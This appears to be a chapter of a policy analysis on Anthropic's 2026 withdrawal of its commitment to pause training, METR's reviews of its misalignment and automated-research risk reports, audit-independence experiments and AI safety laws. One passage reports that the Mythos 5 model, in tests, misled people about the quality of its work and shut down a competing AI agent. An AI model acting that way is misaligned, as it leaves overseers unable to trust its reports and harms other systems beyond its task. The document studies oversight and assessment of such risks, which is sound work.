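OpenAI's managers were free to release or cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had tried to give up some of that freedom in advance. In 2023 it promised to stop training more capable models whenever its safety precautions weren't ready for them, and in February 2026 it withdrew the promise. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would prevent little harm, and might cause some, if its rivals carried on, but it did not claim that the danger had decreased.

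### The promise of 2023

In the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into levels loosely based on the biosafety levels for work with dangerous germs. Each level paired a capability threshold with the precautions required for a model that crossed it. The policy covered catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

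| Level | What a model can do | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess | None |
| 2 (Anthropic's models in 2023) | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful | Protection against opportunistic thieves; training to refuse harmful requests |
| 3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or can begin to operate and copy itself without help | Security that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to beat; release only after experts have tried and failed to get catastrophic help from it |
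| 4 | Left open, to be defined before Anthropic trained a level 3 model | Left open |

Anthropic would test a model each time its effective computing power grew fourfold, and at least every three months. It designed the tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. If a model set off the warning and the next level's precautions weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training. It could resume if it decided the test had been too cautious, but only after writing better tests and changing the policy. The board had to approve any change to the policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent group that helps choose the board. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

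The policy made one exception, for an emergency in which, for example, a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions after consulting governments. Ordinary competition did not qualify. To avoid a "race to the bottom", Anthropic stated in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models did not make the same risk acceptable from its own.

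Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy and stressed that Anthropic was adopting the policy unilaterally.

### Smaller changes in 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, made the testing more flexible. Instead of requiring fixed tests, Anthropic required its staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that frequent deadlines had left too little time to improve the tests. It also dropped the requirement for a fixed safety margin, because nobody could predict a model's abilities well enough to measure one.

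The same version reversed the footnote about competitors. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's comparison of the texts for the research group GovAI, says that under the new clause Anthropic might lower its precautions if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent precautions. Anthropic would then press the American government to regulate. The policy therefore included the argument about rivals 16 months before Anthropic dropped the pause, though few people seem to have noticed. The opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards.

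In March 2025, version 2.1 dropped the promise to define each level's tests before building models of the level below. Anthropic said that dangerous abilities do not fall into neat groups. That is reasonable, but the promise was meant to stop the company from reaching a dangerous level before deciding what to do about it.

Version 2.2 followed on 14 May 2025. It narrowed the range of people from whom Anthropic had to protect a level 3 model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its safeguards. Until then, the only insiders exempted from the security standard were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version exempted all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it launched with level 3 precautions.

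Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. In the policy's log of changes, it argued that a biological catastrophe would require large numbers of people to have a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model anyway. The weak point in this argument is that one thief can publish a stolen model for everyone to use. The likelihood of that may well have been low, but Anthropic cited no new evidence about it in the log. The timing suggests that Anthropic could not meet the old standard by the launch date, although the record does not prove it. The timing would be the same if Anthropic had simply noticed that the footnote was badly worded while preparing to apply it for the first time.

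### What version 3.0 removed and added

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and was a complete rewrite. It separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what the company thought the whole industry should do, and most of the demanding precautions went into the second group.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A model whose precautions are not ready | Do not train or release it | Publish an assessment of the risk and explain any decision to go ahead; delay only in two situations |
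| Security against theft by governments | Required at higher levels | A recommendation to the industry |
| First threshold for automating AI research | A model that can do all the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic | A model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Outside review | Some expert input | Compulsory if a model crosses the research threshold and Anthropic has cut important information from the public report |

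Anthropic kept the level 3 protections and, as Williams and Freund point out, did not weaken any precaution it already had in place. It gave up a promise about the future, so the saving would also come later.

On 10 February, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the research threshold, but that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a documented case that it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing aims of its own. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a much higher one. This resembles NASA's proposal to stop counting cracks as engine failures. But Anthropic was not avoiding the work, because it had already written a report on that danger for Opus 4.6, although the model had not crossed the threshold.

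In place of the pause, Anthropic added two kinds of public document. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, it must describe the dangers of its models and explain whether the benefits justify them. The report also covers models used only by staff if those models pose significant extra risks. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists explicitly non-binding goals, and Anthropic judges whether it has met them. One early goal was to launch some ambitious security projects, which it had done by April. A harder one was to build an internal system that finds ways around its safeguards better than all the participants in its public reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October, almost three months early, based on its own comparison.

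### When Anthropic would still pause, and who decides

Version 3.0 requires a delay in two situations, both involving models past the new research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a good case that the model is safe. Anthropic then has to wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

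The policy does not require a delay when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it is worried about. A clear lead will also be rare. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

Williams and Freund say Anthropic's old policy began with strong precautions that it could relax if competitors fell short, while the new one begins with weaker precautions that it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it is well ahead. The burden of proof shifted in much the same way at Davis-Besse.

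The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and make the final decision on developing or releasing a model. If the decision depends heavily on a comparison with competitors' models, the board and the Trust must also approve it. This is a useful check on the argument most open to abuse, but it applies only when Anthropic admits that it needs the comparison. Anthropic can avoid the check by finding that the risk is low.

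Anthropic has since made three sets of changes:

- Version 3.1, in April 2026, explained that the research threshold meant doubling the speed at which AI abilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. It also stated that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.
- Version 3.2, later that month, let the Trust ask for an outside review and gave it a veto over the choice of reviewers.
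- Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons and the rules for reporting on individual models between Risk Reports.

The second of these made the policy somewhat stricter, because management alone can no longer choose who checks its work.

### The argument from rivals' behaviour

Anthropic's case for dropping the pause combines several claims:

- The danger to the world depends on all the leading developers together.
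- If Anthropic stopped, developers with weaker precautions would go on and set the pace.
- A company that falls behind loses its ability to do useful safety research and to influence policy.
- Some of the precautions needed for future models are beyond any single company.

The first three claims are about *d*, the term for the added chance of an accident in the inequality for judging a cut. Anthropic is saying that *d* is close to zero and may be negative, while the cost of the precaution is very large.

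In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) supports the last claim by quoting a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable governments is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but said this would have defeated their purpose.

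The announcement also describes a problem with the thresholds. Anthropic had hoped that crossing one would be a clear public signal and persuade governments to act. But its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, and the tests weren't good enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Anthropic took the precautions anyway, but the possibility that it had crossed a threshold was a poor argument for asking everyone else to stop.

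If crossing a threshold triggers a pause, a company has a reason not to notice that it has crossed it. Williams and Freund report this as another of Anthropic's justifications, and it is a good one because the company judges its own models. Removing the penalty makes it easier to be honest. There is a little evidence that this worked. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from models acting against human intentions from "very low" to "low", according to the Japanese trade publication ITmedia. In tests, its Mythos 5 model had misled people about the quality of its work and shut down a competing AI agent. None of the other organisations described so far published a revised assessment that rated its own hazard higher than before.

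The strength of the argument depends on the kind of danger. A pause by Anthropic would do little to stop misuse if a competitor already offered an unguarded model. But each company separately risks losing control of its own model. Suppose five companies each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe this way. Their combined annual risk is about 4.9%. If one stops, the risk falls by about a fifth, to 3.9%. To cancel that benefit, the pause would have to raise the risk at each of the other four companies from 1% to about 1.25%.

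Nobody knows whether the absence of one careful company would have that effect. Anthropic gives no estimate of the effect, and concedes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". So the revised assessment is a forecast of how competitors would behave.

### Promises that bend, and rivals who agree

A company's promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping has become expensive, so others can't safely rely on a promise the company can withdraw at that point. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the change broke promises that many people had based important decisions on. He regards the new policy as a plan of action that depends on trust, because Anthropic can rewrite it too.

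Anthropic withdrew the promise before a pause was under way and explained itself in public, which is better than waiting for a crisis and inventing an excuse. But it did so because it saw the higher levels approaching and doubted that it could meet their requirements. According to Semafor, a board member wrote that the company preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had himself tied up because he knew he would want to get loose.

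Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to mildly favour it. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and the 2024 clause already gave it a way to avoid doing so. If Anthropic had kept the promise and used that clause, it would have been tempted to argue that it added little to the danger even when that was false. They preferred an honest statement of what the company would do. They also think something was lost, because a pause would have shown the public that a leading developer was frightened. A Risk Report in which the company concludes that the danger is unacceptable and then defends going ahead would attract much less attention.

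The other major objection is that every competitor can reason the same way. In the example above, each of the five companies may believe that stopping alone is pointless, so all of them continue and the risk stays at 4.9%, even though all five might prefer that everyone stop. There are already signs of this. OpenAI's framework has its own clause about rivals, and Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that, without regulation, no company can slow down alone.

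Anthropic's account of its influence strengthens this objection. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its 2023 policy, and Williams and Freund count a total of 11 companies that have followed it. If other companies copied Anthropic's promises, some may also copy their removal. Amodei calls the good version of this process a "Race to the Top", in which rivals adopt responsible practices to compete for staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says it works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for others. This suggests that falling behind would be less disastrous than the February policy implied.

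Anthropic's best answer, which follows from its premises, is that one company cannot solve this kind of problem by sacrificing itself, and that governments should impose the same rules on everyone. Williams and Freund point out that the company should then be campaigning for strong regulation, and in early 2026 they thought it was doing less than its own argument implied it should.

### Competition, cost and investors

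Anthropic itself cited competition as a motive for the change. Semafor quotes an executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic also wrote, without giving a figure, that it had put the level 3 precautions in place at "reasonable costs" but that this might not be true of higher levels. In version 3.0, it promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better precautions only if they would cost Anthropic about the same as the competitor or less. Version 3.0 also has no promise like the one Anthropic made in 2023 to keep its finances ready for a pause.

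Neither the policy nor the announcement mentions investors, and no document shows that they asked for the change. But Anthropic sold shares to the public nine months later, and a duty to stop training would have been awkward to explain to buyers. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the company's filing for the sale described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and presented it as a possible competitive advantage. Under the research threshold, the same ability counts as a danger. A company could honestly believe both, but Anthropic's investors now have a direct interest in the ability that is supposed to trigger extra precautions.

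Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was harsher, saying that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. That is hard to reconcile with the money Anthropic spent on level 3. Khlaaf also complained more broadly that the policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm chatbots do now, a criticism that would apply to every version of the policy.

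### METR's reviews

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Under an earlier name, it had advised Anthropic on the 2023 policy. Version 3.0 did not yet require outside reviews, but Anthropic invited some as an experiment. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of part of the first Risk Report. It then published an updated review in anticipation of changes to the Risk Report.

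Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case about misalignment on eight claims. Misalignment is the danger that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. The claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that existing safeguards would probably limit the harm. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch errors but can hardly count as independent.

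In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

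The difference between these reasons matters more than the shared conclusion, because a risk kept low only by the models' limitations will rise with each new generation unless the precautions improve too. If good monitoring is keeping the risk low, it may stay low as models improve. Like Alaska Airlines' record under frequent greasing, Anthropic's clean record comes from easier conditions, since its models may not have been able to do much damage if they had tried.

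The review was fairly independent but not very deep. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to remove passages or veto publication, but did neither. Its comments led to minor wording changes and some improvements in METR's methods, and METR kept all its conclusions.

In early November METR went further, with access to internal data and interviews with staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought these models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. It also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI had probably caused most of the speedup. These figures appear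 in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed.

The threshold is a doubling, so an estimate of 1.3 to 3 doesn't settle whether it has been crossed. METR's starting period is also later than the one in the policy. Only models past the threshold can trigger the two kinds of mandatory delay or a mandatory outside review, and under the policy, Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed it.

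Readers cannot check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though it left METR free to publish its main conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, responded in a public post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the removed details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to speed up, which would make the danger worse. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy.

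McCandlish's argument about speeding up rivals is plausible. It also protects Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell which cuts were for safety and which were for profit. METR could at least see what Anthropic removed and say how much it mattered, which nobody outside the Army Corps could have done with the E-99 test.

### The November statement and the six-week delay

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a short statement titled "MisAnthropic", which declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The statement accused the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, staff and public support as it weakened its commitments. The organisers pointed to the February revision in particular,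 and also alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York.

The signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some wanted AI development to slow down, while others, such as Guillaume Verdon, are known for wanting it to speed up. A few, including xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, had ties to other AI companies. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) notes that the statement is an accusation about the company's conduct, not a technical test of its models. The statement is correct that Anthropic dropped the pause, but it does not show that Anthropic's models are more dangerous than anyone else's, and "not a safe AI company" might apply to every company in the AI race.

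That autumn, Amodei had already answered a similar charge from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whose complaints included version 3.0. Amodei replied by listing decisions that had cost the company something, such as delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological information aggressively and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. The blogger thezvi accepts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that these decisions were expensive, but thinks that in several cases other considerations had forced Anthropic to make them.

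The day after the statement, as trading opened, Amodei said that Anthropic would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control. WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, an Associated Press story, quotes the remark. Taken literally, it is close to the promise the company had withdrawn in February, but includes no tests or thresholds.

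Then, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it wanted better security and alignment first. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, as quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, including monitoring, which METR had criticised. Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

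The delay probably cost Anthropic a good deal. A six-week delay would use up nearly half the lead of a company three months ahead of its nearest competitor. Investors did not seem alarmed. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% that day, though one day's price change is weak evidence of how investors viewed a particular piece of news.

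The six-week delay also raises a problem for the argument from rivals' behaviour. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and a short delay is different from an open-ended pause. But Anthropic evidently thought six weeks of extra safety work was worthwhile even if nobody else slowed down. In February it could have kept a promise to pause for about that long while it waited for others to follow. Anthropic chose the standard for restarting and will itself judge whether it has met that standard. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

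## Does it matter who judges? Audit experiments and the rules for AI companies

Like Anthropic, several of the organisations in the earlier cases judged for themselves whether a precaution they paid for was still needed. We can't tell from those cases how much this mattered, because nobody knows what a different assessor would have concluded from the same evidence. Researchers can measure the effect in experiments by randomly assigning assessors to different employers. In the Indian state of Gujarat, a reform that changed who chose and paid pollution auditors, and had their work checked, cut false reports by about 80%.

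### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditors. They visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney smoke, and reported to both the factory and the state regulator. As formal safeguards, the rules limited an audit firm to three years in a row with the same factory and allowed the regulator to ban auditors who filed false reports.

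Regulators, auditors and factories agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. For 24,000, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

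The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial, starting in 2009, that covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, which made four changes together:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
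- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 factories kept the old system. Near the end of the trial, the engineers also made surprise visits to some of them, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the factories' actual emissions. For dust in boiler smoke, the auditors reported 7% of factories over the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% over it. About 73% of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'.

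Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced such reports by about 80%. When an auditor reported a reading as within the limit, the chance that it was really over fell from roughly 1 in 3 under the old system to about 1 in 12 under the new one.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported differently under each, so the improvement did not come from honest firms volunteering for the new system.

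The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of that difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement was mainly in water pollution and at the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think this reflects how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was just over, so accurate reports seem to have changed factories' behaviour mainly when they were likely to bring severe penalties.

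Because the four changes came as a package, the trial cannot show which mattered most. The auditors' reported readings jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but that comparison was not randomised. The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost an extra $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300. They warned that results might weaken over time, for example if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

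### Forensic experts and the side that hired them

An auditor who makes up a reading presumably knows it, but Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested whether specialists who are trying to be honest also favour the side that hires them. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess sex offenders from case files. A lawyer briefed each expert for 15 minutes, telling some that he worked for the prosecution and others that he worked for the defence. There was no court case, everyone scored the same files, and the researchers had chosen each expert's side at random. Only four of the experts guessed the truth, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*.

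The experts used two standard scoring tools: the PCL-R, a checklist of psychopathic traits, and the Static-99, which estimates the risk of another sexual offence. On the PCL-R, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. In research settings, two people scoring the same offender usually agree to within two points. When the researchers paired each prosecution expert with each defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs. Ordinary disagreement would produce a gap that large in fewer than 3% of pairs. The usual cutoff for psychopathy is 30, so a six-point difference could change how a court sees someone.

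The largest average difference in the experiment between prosecution and defence experts' scores for the same offender was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average prosecution expert scored that offender higher than about 80% of the defence experts did.

Earlier studies of real trials had found similar gaps, but lawyers may have hired experts who already agreed with them. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) explains that random assignment removes this possibility. The experts' experience and attitudes to sex offenders did not explain the difference either. The gap was smaller on the Static-99, which Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training* describes as more structured and less dependent on judgement.

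The experts knew that this kind of bias existed but tended to think it affected other people. Those in public jobs suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. If the engineers and managers in the earlier cases were similar, their sincerity is weak evidence that money didn't influence them.

### Weaker results in later experiments

Later experiments have not always found such a clear effect. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises a 2016 experiment in which 100 experts on child witnesses reviewed a police interview with a child who might have been abused. The side that hired the experts influenced which points they planned to stress in court, but only when the interview had been done fairly well. When the police had asked badly leading questions, experts on both sides concentrated on the flaws. The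 hiring side had no significant effect on how the experts rated the child's accuracy or the quality of the interview.

In *The use of alternative scenarios in assessing the reliability of victims' statements* (2023), Arbiyah and colleagues report an experiment with 205 law and criminology students in Belgium and the Netherlands. Each student read an abuse case, some with a covering letter from a prosecutor or a defence lawyer, and the letters made no difference to their ratings. Similar letters had swayed students in three earlier experiments. This one took place online, and nearly half of those who started dropped out. Many of the students may therefore not have felt that they were working for anyone.

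Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, tested 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany. Each participant was told that the defence, the lawyers supporting the prosecution or the court had hired them. The three groups did not differ significantly in how credible they found a child's accusation. But participants on the defence side put more weight on evidence against the child's statement than those on the prosecution side. Half the participants also used a structured method for comparing rival explanations, but it did not noticeably reduce this bias.

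So an expert's verdict does not always depend on which side hired them. The effect was clearest when working professionals believed they were doing a real, paid job and had a lot of room for judgement. Most people who assess hazards are in the same position. A change of emphasis can matter even if the assessor's conclusion stays the same, because managers may see only the evidence the assessor chose to include.

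### What carries over to rare disasters

In Gujarat, an engineer could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney again. An assessor's claim that a reactor has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious accident each year can't be checked this way. The reactor has a 99.8% chance of running for 20 years without a serious accident if the assessor is right, and still a 98% chance if the true risk is 1 in 1,000. A regulator therefore can't use the accident record to decide which assessors deserve a bonus.

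But hazard assessments also contain many facts that others can check. A second mechanic can measure the wear in a jackscrew, and NRC staff could have checked FirstEnergy's claim that earlier inspections had covered the whole reactor lid. Outsiders with access to an AI company's model could repeat a random fifth of the company's safety tests. These checks would catch invented or careless results, but not bad reasoning from accurate ones. The Army Corps, for example, correctly measured how far its test wall in Louisiana moved, but drew the wrong conclusion about other walls.

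Even for risks that nobody can measure, a regulator could choose the assessor for each plant or AI model and pay them from a central fund, using a fee collected from every company. But the Gujarat trial does not show that this would work without the repeat measurements. Duflo and colleagues thought higher pay would have changed little by itself, because auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on as before.

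The forensic experiment resembles hazard assessment more closely, since nobody knew the correct score. For the same reason, it cannot show whether the prosecution's or the defence's experts were nearer the truth. An assessor chosen by a company's critics might well exaggerate the danger, as the company's own assessor might play it down. Hiring both would still have some value, because a large gap between their assessments would show that the answer depended heavily on judgement.

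Neither experiment tested a company's own staff, since the auditors and the forensic experts were outsiders working for a client. An employee depends on one organisation for their whole salary, which probably makes the pressure stronger, but employees also know things that outsiders don't.

### The case for judging from inside

That knowledge is the best argument for letting an organisation assess itself. A pollution auditor can do the job in a day with standard equipment, but learning how a particular reactor or AI model could fail might take months. Duflo and colleagues concede a similar point about financial auditors, who they suggest might need to stay with a client for more than a year because its books take time to learn. Outsiders also depend on the information the organisation gives them, as the NRC did when it used FirstEnergy's figures and METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's report.

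However, as with NASA's estimates for the shuttle, the insiders who understand a risk best may not be the ones who sign the assessment.

Another argument is that a separate safety department lets everyone else stop caring about safety. Elon Musk made this argument in February 2026, when his company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, was losing many of its senior people. Jimmy Ba, the co-founder in charge of research and safety, announced on 10 February that he was leaving. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that another co-founder and at least six other researchers had already left within a few weeks. Former employees said that there was hardly any safety team left. Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety" (MEXC, *Everyone's job is safety*, 2026). He called safety departments fake and powerless, and said they existed to calm outsiders. He added that Tesla and SpaceX had no safety team either.

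Musk has a point about powerless departments. A safety team that cannot delay a release, or get the computing power it needs, may do more for a company's reputation than for its safety. But when safety is everyone's job, each person can assume that somebody else is doing it, which is roughly what happened with the Alaska Airlines jackscrew. Tesla and SpaceX are also poor comparisons, because the American government crash-tests cars and licenses rocket launches whether or not the manufacturers have safety departments.

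Former employees said xAI cared little about safety. One said, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company", as quoted in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. That person also said Musk regarded safety measures as censorship and had pushed for a less restricted model. Musk said some of the departures were part of a reorganisation to help the company work faster. The former employees were anonymous and may have had grudges, but there was also public evidence of safety problems. OECD's *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that Grok had produced more than a million sexualised images, some of them manipulated pictures of minors.

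One former engineer, Devin Kim, has complained under his own name, suing xAI in June 2026. He alleges that the company fired him in September 2025 for raising concerns about Grok's safety, shortly before he was due to present them to its leaders. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports the claim, which is only his side of the dispute. If it is true, it badly weakens Musk's argument that safety is everyone's job, because employees can't take responsibility for safety if they are fired for raising concerns.

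An organisation can use both inside knowledge and outside checks. Its own staff could do most of the assessment, while outsiders chosen and paid by someone else repeat a randomly selected part of it.

### What the law requires of AI companies

AI companies' safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. California, New York and the European Union have since turned parts of them into legal duties, but all three still leave most of the judgement to the companies.

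| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| Who sets the capability thresholds | The company | The company | The company, but regulators can challenge them |
| Who may see the evidence | The public sees the framework and summaries of risk assessments; the state also gets confidential summaries about internal use | Much the same | Regulators see the full framework and a report on each model; the public sees summaries at most |
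| Can a company weaken its framework? | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | Yes, on much the same terms | Yes, but it must explain the change to regulators and still meet the Act's requirements |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### California

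SB 53 made California the first American state with a law specifically about frontier AI safety, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework (official summary on CalMatters) and update it every year (ZwillGen, 2025). The law's threshold for a catastrophe is roughly the same as the one in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage), but each company decides which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger precautions.

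When a large company releases a new frontier model, it has to publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved, though it does not have to involve any. For models that it uses internally, it sends confidential summaries of the risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services. GovBuddy's *SB 53* notes that the public cannot get these through a records request. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that lawmakers removed these internal assessments from the bill's public disclosure rules and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The secrecy matters because some of the dangers that worry AI companies most, such as a model that speeds up AI research, could arise before any release.

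Companies may not make false or misleading statements about these risks, but the California Legislature analysis lists an exemption for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Punishing honest mistakes would be harsh, but the law is better suited to dishonesty like that in Gujarat than to the bias among the forensic experts, who mostly seem to have believed their own scores.

A company can break the law by ignoring its own framework, but not simply by writing a weak one, which gives it a reason to promise less. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with such laws, so it is unclear how far SB 53 would hold the company to its older Preparedness Framework. Companies must publish changes to their frameworks and explain them, which makes it harder to drop a written precaution quietly. This requirement would do less to stop a company from shortening its testing,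 unless the framework had promised a certain amount of testing time.

### New York

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a final version in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). No company had to obey it at the start of December 2026. It requires the same framework and public reports as California's law, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

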